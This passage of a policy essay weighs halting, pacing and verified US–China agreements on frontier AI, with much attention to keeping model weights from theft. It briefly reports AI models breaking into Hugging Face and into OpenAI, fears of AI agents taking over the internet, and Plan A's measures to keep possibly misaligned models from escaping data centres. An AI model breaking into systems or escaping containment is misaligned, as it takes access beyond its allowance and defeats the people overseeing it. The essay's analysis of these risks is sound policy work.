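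The case for halting also depends on how much more a thief could gain from the next model than from the current one. Halting prevents little extra damage if the next model is only slightly better, but a theft would be far more serious if that model could automate AI research. The original company frameworks took account of this by letting developers continue up to a capability threshold and requiring a halt only if the protections for that threshold weren't ready. Under that rule, a developer that starts its security work early enough may never have to stop.

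Once the defences are ready, the halting rule alone lets development resume at full speed, while supporters of securing first would begin to slow it down. In the essay, Harjas values the American lead as a way to keep development slow and safe, and so would probably join them.

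## The case for modest pacing within the lead

In 2026 several leading AI developers backed a milder idea, slowing down by less than their lead over China. They could begin without a treaty or perfect security, because a delay shorter than the lead doesn't require China's cooperation, and a short delay adds little to the damage a theft would do.

The leader in the earlier examples is nine months ahead of an equally fast rival. If it slows down enough to reach a dangerous level of capability one month late, it keeps eight months of its lead. A theft on the first day would put it one month behind the thief, compared with six months behind after a six-month pause.

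### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

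The AI workers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but did want the ability to slow down later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their number began at 1,171 and later passed 1,300, according to the think tank IFP. By the first evening, 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had signed, according to a tally quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

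Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the statement played down the danger. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he doubts that security measures could contain a superintelligent machine that improves itself. His objection is about containment, and security against human thieves would still be useful in the years or months before such a machine exists.

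### Amodei's September plan

Amodei had earlier called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones slowed. He changed his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, for two reasons. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

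He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models can teach them a great deal, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. His plan has three steps:

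1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its models and training methods. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they would need government support.
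3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, take the risks American companies were avoiding and perhaps gain military dominance.

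Domestic coordination matters because one company's lead over its domestic rivals is usually shorter than the country's lead over China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that slows down alone can therefore give up only its few months' lead before a domestic rival passes it. If all the American developers slow down together, they can use part of the longer lead over China.

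### The November sequel and what it asks of security

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible US law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

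The proposal addresses security through risk assessments, which companies would have to complete whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessments would cover security as well as alignment and monitoring, according to the proposal as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Neither the three steps nor the five principles include a separate item on theft.

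The essay is more concrete about Anthropic's own security, which Amodei gives as one of the two main reasons for the six-week pretraining delay described earlier.

Amodei also wants to slow China down. He would keep US export controls on chips while seeking cooperation on AI safety, and he supports three chip bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI and credits export controls with protecting the American advantage in it. If the controls work, Chinese developers will need longer to catch up, which gives American developers more time. The controls would also limit how quickly a Chinese developer could build on a stolen model.

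### Why a waiting period still needs guards

The most specific measure in the sequel is a *waiting period*. A developer that has trained a significantly better model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let an agency extend the wait substantially. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

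Anthropic will try a modest form of pacing in which, for 14 days, it does not apply a new frontier model "to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). This seems to leave the company free to use the model for safety research or sell access to it.

The finished weights are on the developer's servers during the waiting period, and a thief wouldn't have to wait to use them. If a rival with enough chips stole the model on the first day of a 60-day wait, it could use the model for research almost 60 days before the developer did. With a 14-day wait, that advantage would last at most two weeks.

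Developers can secure a model more tightly if nobody needs to use it. Nolan reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in and restricted researchers' access to it. But a waiting period is most useful if safety researchers and outside evaluators can study the model, so some copies have to keep running. The embedded evaluators would also increase the number of people with legitimate access, although the developer could let them test the model without letting them copy its weights.

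### How much time the measures would gain

A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. In a 60-day wait, the developer does the equivalent of 120 days of unaided research instead of 180. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the difference in 20 days. The wait therefore sets the developer back about 20 days, and it loses more time with each later model.

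The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland, a researcher there, used it to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate how long such a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
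|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. He also generously assumes that the 60 to 90 day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A developer that applied it only to major new models would probably lose less time.

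Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", which may be true for a company with a lead of a few months. But a later training run can use whatever the researchers learned while they waited, so the delay to later progress may be much shorter than the delay to this model.

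Some readers wondered whether the six weeks were a real delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computing power to the next stage. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Embedded evaluators could settle questions like this if they were allowed to publish what they found.

OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning in August, described earlier, directly affected its research. The US government caused other delays in 2026, including a several-week suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and a slower rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Those restrictions kept models from customers, but a developer that can't sell a model may still be able to use it to build the next one. A waiting period restricts the developer's own research.

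### Whether the lead is long enough

Amodei's proposals would gain much less than the extra year or two he hopes for. Gould and Bostock make this point about the waiting period, which at 126 days is only about a third of a year. The size of the lead also limits the delay. If American developers are 6 to 12 months ahead of China and keep three months in reserve, they can delay by three to nine months. A four-month delay is therefore possible if the lead is at least seven months, but a full year is too long even if the lead is 12 months.

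American developers could gain a year or two only if they had a longer lead or China agreed to slow down too. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months through action on chips and distillation. That would come closer to being enough, but a single theft would ruin a plan that used up most of the lead. Developers can reasonably try waiting two weeks even without strong security, but they would need far better protection to rely on a lead for a year.

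Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short. His group believes that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the one in its *AI 2040: Plan A*. If China proved determined to race no matter what, the group would fall back on a stronger form of pacing within the lead, in which American developers continue as slowly as they can without losing.

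Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and he considers international coordination desirable but difficult. If he is right, a few months near the most dangerous stage could matter a great deal, but if the problem takes ten years, a four-month delay changes little unless it leads to a longer one. Lifland still welcomes the delay, partly because it would give Anthropic practice in slowing down, but he wants it to be longer.

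Olle Häggström, another and much less patient critic, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replies, using rough odds, that if AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic in front and a 60 per cent chance with a competitor in front, Anthropic makes matters worse by stopping alone. This argument depends entirely on those odds, and it is not an argument against stopping together.

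Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts much of Amodei's answer on China. He agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also supports the three chip bills, though he hasn't studied them fully. But he thinks Amodei merely asserts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough, and he considers even the best current standards woefully inadequate. By staying in front, Anthropic also encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says a leading company has more influence on how carefully its competitors work.

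### Who sets the pace

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race when the company was winning it and preparing to go public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, but Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei's proposed law would partly answer this objection by giving the government the final decision.

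A government would still need a workable rule. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues for pacing over a pause because a country that stops may have to resume from a worse position, but Leicht thinks nobody has yet worked out what pacing means in practice. Amodei has proposed capability thresholds. Lifland would instead limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Capability thresholds could give a developer a reason to improve its security, while a limit on computing power would slow the developer down whether or not its models were secure.

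Basing the pace on the size of the lead is also hard because there may be no single lead to measure. Bauschard notes that one country can have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or weapons that use AI. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but wants supporters of the race to explain which advantage matters and how long it would last. If American developers overestimate the lead, they could fall behind while believing they were still ahead.

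### Responses to pacing and China

Some American critics think any slowdown is too risky. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan helps Beijing. Amodei's limit addresses that worry, but it works only if developers know how large their lead is and can keep Chinese rivals from stealing their models.

The opposite worry is that China will see pacing as a way to keep it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The third step of Amodei's plan runs into this difficulty because it asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's chip supply. A modest slowdown is possible without China's consent, but a longer one probably requires it.

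An account published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown or pause. It calls this a pause with "strict limitations" that would provide a buffer period. Participants in the American debate treat pacing and pausing as quite different policies, but the Fudan account distinguishes between them less sharply.

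## The case for a verified agreement

A slowdown that lasts for years probably needs limits that bind rivals as well. Supporters of this approach want the United States and China to agree on how far and how fast AI may advance, and to rely on *verification*, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is complying.

If the leader in the earlier examples stopped alone for a year, it would fall three months behind its equally fast rival. If both stopped under an agreement, the leader would keep its nine-month lead, whether the pause lasted one year or ten. A theft would still bring the rival level with the leader, but a rival that kept to the agreement could not use the stolen model to go past the limit. The purpose of security would then be to stop a cheat from reaching the dangerous level before anyone notices.

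### Controlling the chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the most detailed plan of this kind. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. Ryan Greenblatt, whose own Plan A rested on a similar agreement, is one of the six authors.

The two governments would not need to trust each other. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how they would control compute in three steps:

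1. **New chips.** Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, nearly all of them in the United States, China or places under their influence. The two governments tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors.
2. **Existing chips.** Most are in data centres the size of small cities that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Investigators trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent of all chips.
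3. **Audited data centres.** Both countries move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other side's auditors check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the cost of the first hardware at under $10 billion. Later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

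Existing companies continue to train models at these sites, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work on alignment.

Auditors also have to know what the chips are doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with the chip time it used. In its example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute used for improving capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent. The paper concedes that basic logging would not hold up against a company determined to cheat, but argues that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

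### Why the research is public and the weights are not

Under Plan A, companies publish their AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the public could, roughly speaking, see whatever a company's researchers see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. The weights and customers' data would stay protected. Even the researchers would have no direct access to the weights.

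The authors give up the secrecy of know-how mainly because open research is easier to police. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and helped produce a report on the risks at four leading developers. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. If the research were public, outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at spotting violations and would have a reason to report them.

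Publication also weakens the incentive to race for better techniques, because no company could keep one to itself. Know-how is hard to contain anyway, and publishing it lets other companies and countries catch up. The AI Futures Project wants this because it fears that a few people could otherwise control the most powerful AI.

Under Plan A, almost all the chips on which someone could use a published technique are in audited data centres, but a thief could run stolen weights where the auditors could not see them.

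Plan A also aims to stop the models from escaping. It does not assume that models as capable as top experts will be fully aligned, so it relies on data centres that the models cannot leave. Alexander writes that network connections would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and that guards would search people for USB drives. Copying out a two-terabyte model over 20 years works out at about 25 kilobits per second, less than half the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. A site serving millions of customers would have to send out data much faster than that, so it would need other defences or a much larger model.

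### What a stolen model could do

A thief can run a stolen frontier model on a few dozen chips, few enough to hide. The model could then help with hacking or weapons design, without safeguards or monitoring. With so few chips, the thief could not run millions of copies or train a better model quickly.

In the two-company example, Company X needed eight months at full speed to get from a model that automates most AI research to superintelligence. A secret project that stole that model and had 1.5 per cent of X's compute, the share of chips that the search might miss, would need about 44 years if its speed were proportional to its compute. That figure is too high, because the project could also use everything the open projects published. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates somewhat more than a decade for a country that hides 1.5 per cent of its chips.

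Plan A would also reduce the incentive to steal models, because everyone in the world could use them legally. A thief would mainly gain unsupervised use and, if the agreement failed, a head start.

### An agreement that restricts research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter arrangement. They want a halt that could last for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unregulated. The upper limit is about a quarter of the operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025.

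Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take roughly two to four years to reach the upper limit if they ran at half their top speed.

The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in less than four years 1.5 per cent of today's chips could do what all of them can do now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might have little warning of another such discovery. Plan A addresses the same danger differently, by steering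 companies towards larger training runs and away from new algorithms.

Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Companies train them below a rising ceiling | Nobody trains them during the halt |
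| Research | Public | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Main security task | Guard ever more capable weights for a decade or more | Stop people from producing or spreading banned know-how |
| Most capable model a thief could take | One as good as the best human experts | One trained before the halt |

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of an agreement. They thought the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, so the United States would be giving up a fairly short lead.

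The strict agreement requires less weight security only if it starts early enough. Scher and colleagues want it to start before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research, because once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as what they train. They wrote this in November 2025. By July 2026, the signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement thought companies could be close to having such a model.

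### Keeping weights where inspectors can find them

Verification is much easier for training than for use. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place, but 16 H100s have enough memory to hold a trillion-weight model compressed to one byte per weight. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring under the strict agreement could therefore run a stolen frontier model, though slowly.

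If copies of a dangerous model spread, inspectors would have to watch every small computing cluster in the world. Keeping all the copies at a few known sites may be the only practical way to monitor how people use the model. One leaked copy would defeat the monitoring, so the sites need strong security, and each country needs some way to check the other's security. Otherwise a government could give a copy to its own secret project and, if anyone found out, claim that it had been stolen.

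Verification could leak sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and an inspector who knows a site's defences in detail is well placed to help someone get past them. But a developer that refuses inspections gives its rival no reason to believe that it is keeping to the limits.

Some checks reveal little private information. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the capacity of the cables leaving a building without reading any data. Rodriguez and Cox also mention kits that would let existing chips run models but not train them, and auditing tools that protect private information. Engineers still have to develop both and show that they work.

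### Hidden compute

Both plans depend on finding nearly all the chips, and the United States has had trouble tracking the ones it already restricts. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace Nvidia chips that probably reached China despite American export controls. Some went through South-East Asia, and universities acquired others. Sales records may therefore lead investigators to the wrong country. Investigators would have more evidence under an agreement, including electricity use, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections, but China would have to allow the inspections.

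The missing share matters a great deal. If the secret project in the earlier calculation had 5 per cent of X's compute, the 44 years it needed would fall to 13, and with 10 per cent it would need less than seven. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Cheating inside known data centres could matter even more. If Dean and Larsen's 6 per cent error means 6 per cent of a company's compute, a company could hide more work in its logs than in a secret building.

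Kokotajlo replies that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. That is probably true while the open projects are advancing, but a secret project could catch up once they pause in the mid-2030s. This is one reason Alexander thinks the countries should finish what they want to do under the agreement within a decade or two.

### What remains if the agreement collapses

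Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement will collapse. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before breaking down, but the nuclear deal with Iran, by Alexander's count, barely lasted two years.

If the deal collapsed, the world could be in a faster race than before, because the countries would have kept building data centres. Kokotajlo thinks they might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute. Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down, and calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

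That would slow the race, but it would not restore the American lead. China would still have years of published research, and a government could keep the weights of the latest models on a few portable drives. Both countries would restart from a much more advanced point than in 2029, with little or no gap between them. Security would also matter more from then on, because a stolen model could again help one country overtake the other.

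The strict agreement would leave the countries with less new know-how to race with. But the chips would still exist, so a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them, which might give the world a decade or more of warning. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

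### Whether either country would sign

Alexander thinks China has good reasons to accept Plan A, because it shares many American worries about AI and, being behind, would gain from a tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the terms most attractive to China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept the United States well ahead would look like containment to Beijing. Better verification could help detect cheating, but it would not settle this dispute over who ends up ahead.

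Cotra also expects resistance at home, since American companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and thinks a more limited system built on outside auditors is more likely. American voters may be more receptive to a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, though they might not accept China catching up.

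Salib and a co-author, Simon Goldstein, want the United States to offer China a deal that slows both countries, since China will not accept permanent second place, and to threaten to throttle China if it refuses. China would get relief from the throttling in return for pacing its own AI.

The obvious way to throttle China's AI development is to restrict its chip supply, so the threat is only as strong as American export controls. Kondi's findings suggest that some chips get past them. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes the United States as choosing between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them firmly, and expects something in between. Weak security would also undermine the threat, because China would lose less by refusing a deal if it could steal each new American model.

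*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the Chinese government has little willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety or to abide by them. Verification is meant to deal with broken commitments, but it can't help with unwillingness to make them. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping slowdown unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Plan A puts the chance of something like its proposal happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

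Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could distil or steal would be less capable. Until China signed an agreement, however, the United States would be slowing down alone and would still have to protect its lead.

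## The case that no pause can be secured

Every plan described so far depends to some degree on keeping model weights away from thieves. Some security specialists, investors and AI researchers doubt that any developer can do this against a determined state. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, half-jokingly calls such people "security doomers". They think either that nobody can protect AI systems from the most sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth the effort. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disagrees but considers the view reasonable. If it is right, a leader that pauses can't count on keeping even a long lead.

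### Why attackers have the advantage

One successful attack is enough to steal a model. RAND listed 38 methods of getting at a model's weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' equipment and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. One method requires only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

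States also know about weaknesses that defenders don't. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker hasn't yet found or fixed. In an earlier study that RAND cites, half of these flaws stayed unknown to outsiders for at least five years after an attacker first found them. Chinese law requires anyone who discovers one to tell the state before telling the maker. A developer might cope with an attacker that has two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 could get past several layers of defence.

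Frontier models are also hard to isolate. In the online discussion that produced the two-company example, one researcher argued that attackers have an extreme advantage when a system needs internet access or thousands of people need to use it. The researcher expected both to be true of the weights of released models, and thought protecting them from states would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. SecurityWeek quotes RAND's 2024 report as calling the protection of internet-connected models against the most capable attackers "currently not feasible".

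Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gave a US government commission two further reasons for concern in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. He said that many AI developers are young companies with little experience of sophisticated spying, and that they often make their money by giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. He also warned that AI could undermine layered defences, because an AI attacker can keep probing until it finds the gaps. In April 2026 Lohn considered the danger from AI-assisted attacks more hypothetical than real. Since then an OpenAI model has broken into Hugging Face, and Hacktron has used Claude to break into OpenAI.

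### What states have already broken into

Sceptics can point to a long record of successful attacks on important targets. RAND, Lohn and Brundage between them cite these cases:

| Target | What happened | How the attackers did it |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment site | The United States and Israel sabotaged it with the Stuxnet program | At least four zero-days, at a reported cost of about $1 billion |
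| Google and other American technology companies, 2009 | Chinese hackers stole trade secrets in Operation Aurora | Deceptive messages aimed at chosen employees |
| US Office of Personnel Management | Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications | Probably by deceiving staff |
| Kaspersky, a computer security company | Spies infected employees' iPhones | Four zero-days |
| US National Security Agency | Chinese hackers obtained one of its secret attack methods and used it for at least four years before anyone found out | Not publicly known |

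The Kaspersky and NSA cases support the sceptics most strongly, because both organisations have great expertise in computer security. The record as a whole is less discouraging. Lohn says that most major intrusions succeeded because of basic lapses, such as default passwords, unencrypted data or logins that needed only a password. We can learn little from those cases about how a target without such weaknesses would fare. Iran took serious precautions at Natanz, but the attackers only had to get a small program in, whereas someone stealing a frontier model has to get terabytes out.

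We also can't infer from these cases how often such attacks succeed. Failed attacks rarely become public, which makes attackers look more successful than they are, but the best attacks stay secret, which has the opposite effect.

### Claims that spies are already inside

Some sceptics think that China has already penetrated the leading American developers. In March 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen compared their security to Swiss cheese (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*). He added that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately, but later said he didn't want this and was mostly mocking the company's secrecy. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, agreed that a state could easily steal its intellectual property. Neither offered evidence of a theft.

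In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI draw on interviews with more than 100 specialists to make the stronger claim that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their laboratory was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. Harris and Harris argue that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". If so, a developer that thinks it can use nine months of lead to pause or slow down may have no lead.

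These insiders are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they said. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights. Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind American ones, according to Lohn. If Chinese companies had been getting American weights regularly, the gap would probably be smaller, although an intelligence agency could be keeping stolen models for its own use.

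Theft may become more common even if little has occurred so far. Lohn thinks China had limited reason to steal AI until recently, but that leading models now offer a real advantage in hacking. When he testified, Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China could learn what the model was capable of only by stealing it. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US AI companies were now prime targets. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American efforts to catch foreign spies had fallen far behind.

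### Security that would stop the research

Greenblatt proposed a standard of an 80 to 90 per cent chance of keeping a model's weights safe for two years. A commenter who had worked in formal computer security objected sharply, and thought that no known measures could achieve this for a file in use and that RAND's recommendations did not cover many standard spying techniques. Greenblatt defended the standard but thought developers might soon need even more protection, against a larger attack than any state had yet attempted.

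The commenter also doubted that any developer would adopt all of RAND's measures, since a requirement to isolate its network, or to vet all its suppliers, would be enough to make it refuse. In the commenter's experience, organisations told that only one measure would give them the security they wanted usually rejected it, chose a much weaker substitute and pretended it was just as good. A developer that did adopt all the measures would practically have to shut down, leaving the lead to a less careful rival.

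Brundage accepts much of this argument and thinks that some extreme security measures could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. If only a few employees can use the weights, others find it harder to contribute, and if teams can't share ideas, fewer people look at each problem. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign citizens that American developers depend on. When he wrote in early 2025, no developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a rival.

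The objection that strict security slows research is weaker during a pause, because a developer that has stopped improving its models has already given up that speed. It could take its newest model off every network, though this would make the model harder for safety researchers to study. But it would have to prepare the defences before the pause, while it was still competing and a slowdown would hurt it more, and RAND thought that some SL5 measures could take years to put in place.

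### Racing, agreeing or preparing

People who expect secrecy to fail disagree about what to do. Some want the United States to keep racing because they think a delay would only give away its lead. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article from August 2026, compares a pause by one country to unilateral disarmament. It notes that four more countries acquired nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers. It also argues that dangerous AI has already spread, citing Chinese hackers who used a freely downloadable model to help them attack Taiwanese government websites.

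The article bases its argument on the spread of AI and the failure of treaties. Theft would weaken its case for racing. If a rival steals each new model three months after the leader finishes it, a leader that pauses for three months loses its lead. But a leader that races never has models more than three months ahead of those its rival can use, and everything it builds soon helps that rival.

Others would give up secrecy and build AI in the open. *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), the venture capital firm a16z's summary of an interview with its co-founder Ben Horowitz, calls keeping secrets at Google and OpenAI a "delusion" because the companies employ so many Chinese nationals. Their nationality is not evidence that any of them leaked secrets. Open development might help American companies win users, but it would leave no protected lead to use for a pause.

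In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) favour measured pacing and international agreements instead. They argue that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Even so, the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. The United States has held some technological leads for decades, such as in stealth aircraft, but Arbel and Tokson say these depended on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that were much harder to copy.

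*We need a hardware moratorium now* also predicts that secrecy will fail, and concludes that governments should control chips because they are the only physical bottleneck. An agreement to control chips could slow the training of new models even after a theft. Like the agreements described earlier, it would still need some security for existing models.

The commenter who challenged Greenblatt would put more effort into limiting the harm after a theft, but expected developers to resist because they would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail. Lohn notes that developers can give defenders early access to models that find software flaws, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing, and that AI can help install the fixes as well as write them. If Chinese developers are half a year behind, defenders have only about that long to prepare, even without a theft. Installing fixes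 is often slow because some computers are hard to shut down or restart. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. These preparations make a theft less harmful, but they do not restore the leading developer's advantage.

### Brundage's reply

Brundage wants developers to concentrate on protecting the weights of their most important models, and gives four reasons for thinking that they could succeed. He doesn't claim that they can protect everything.

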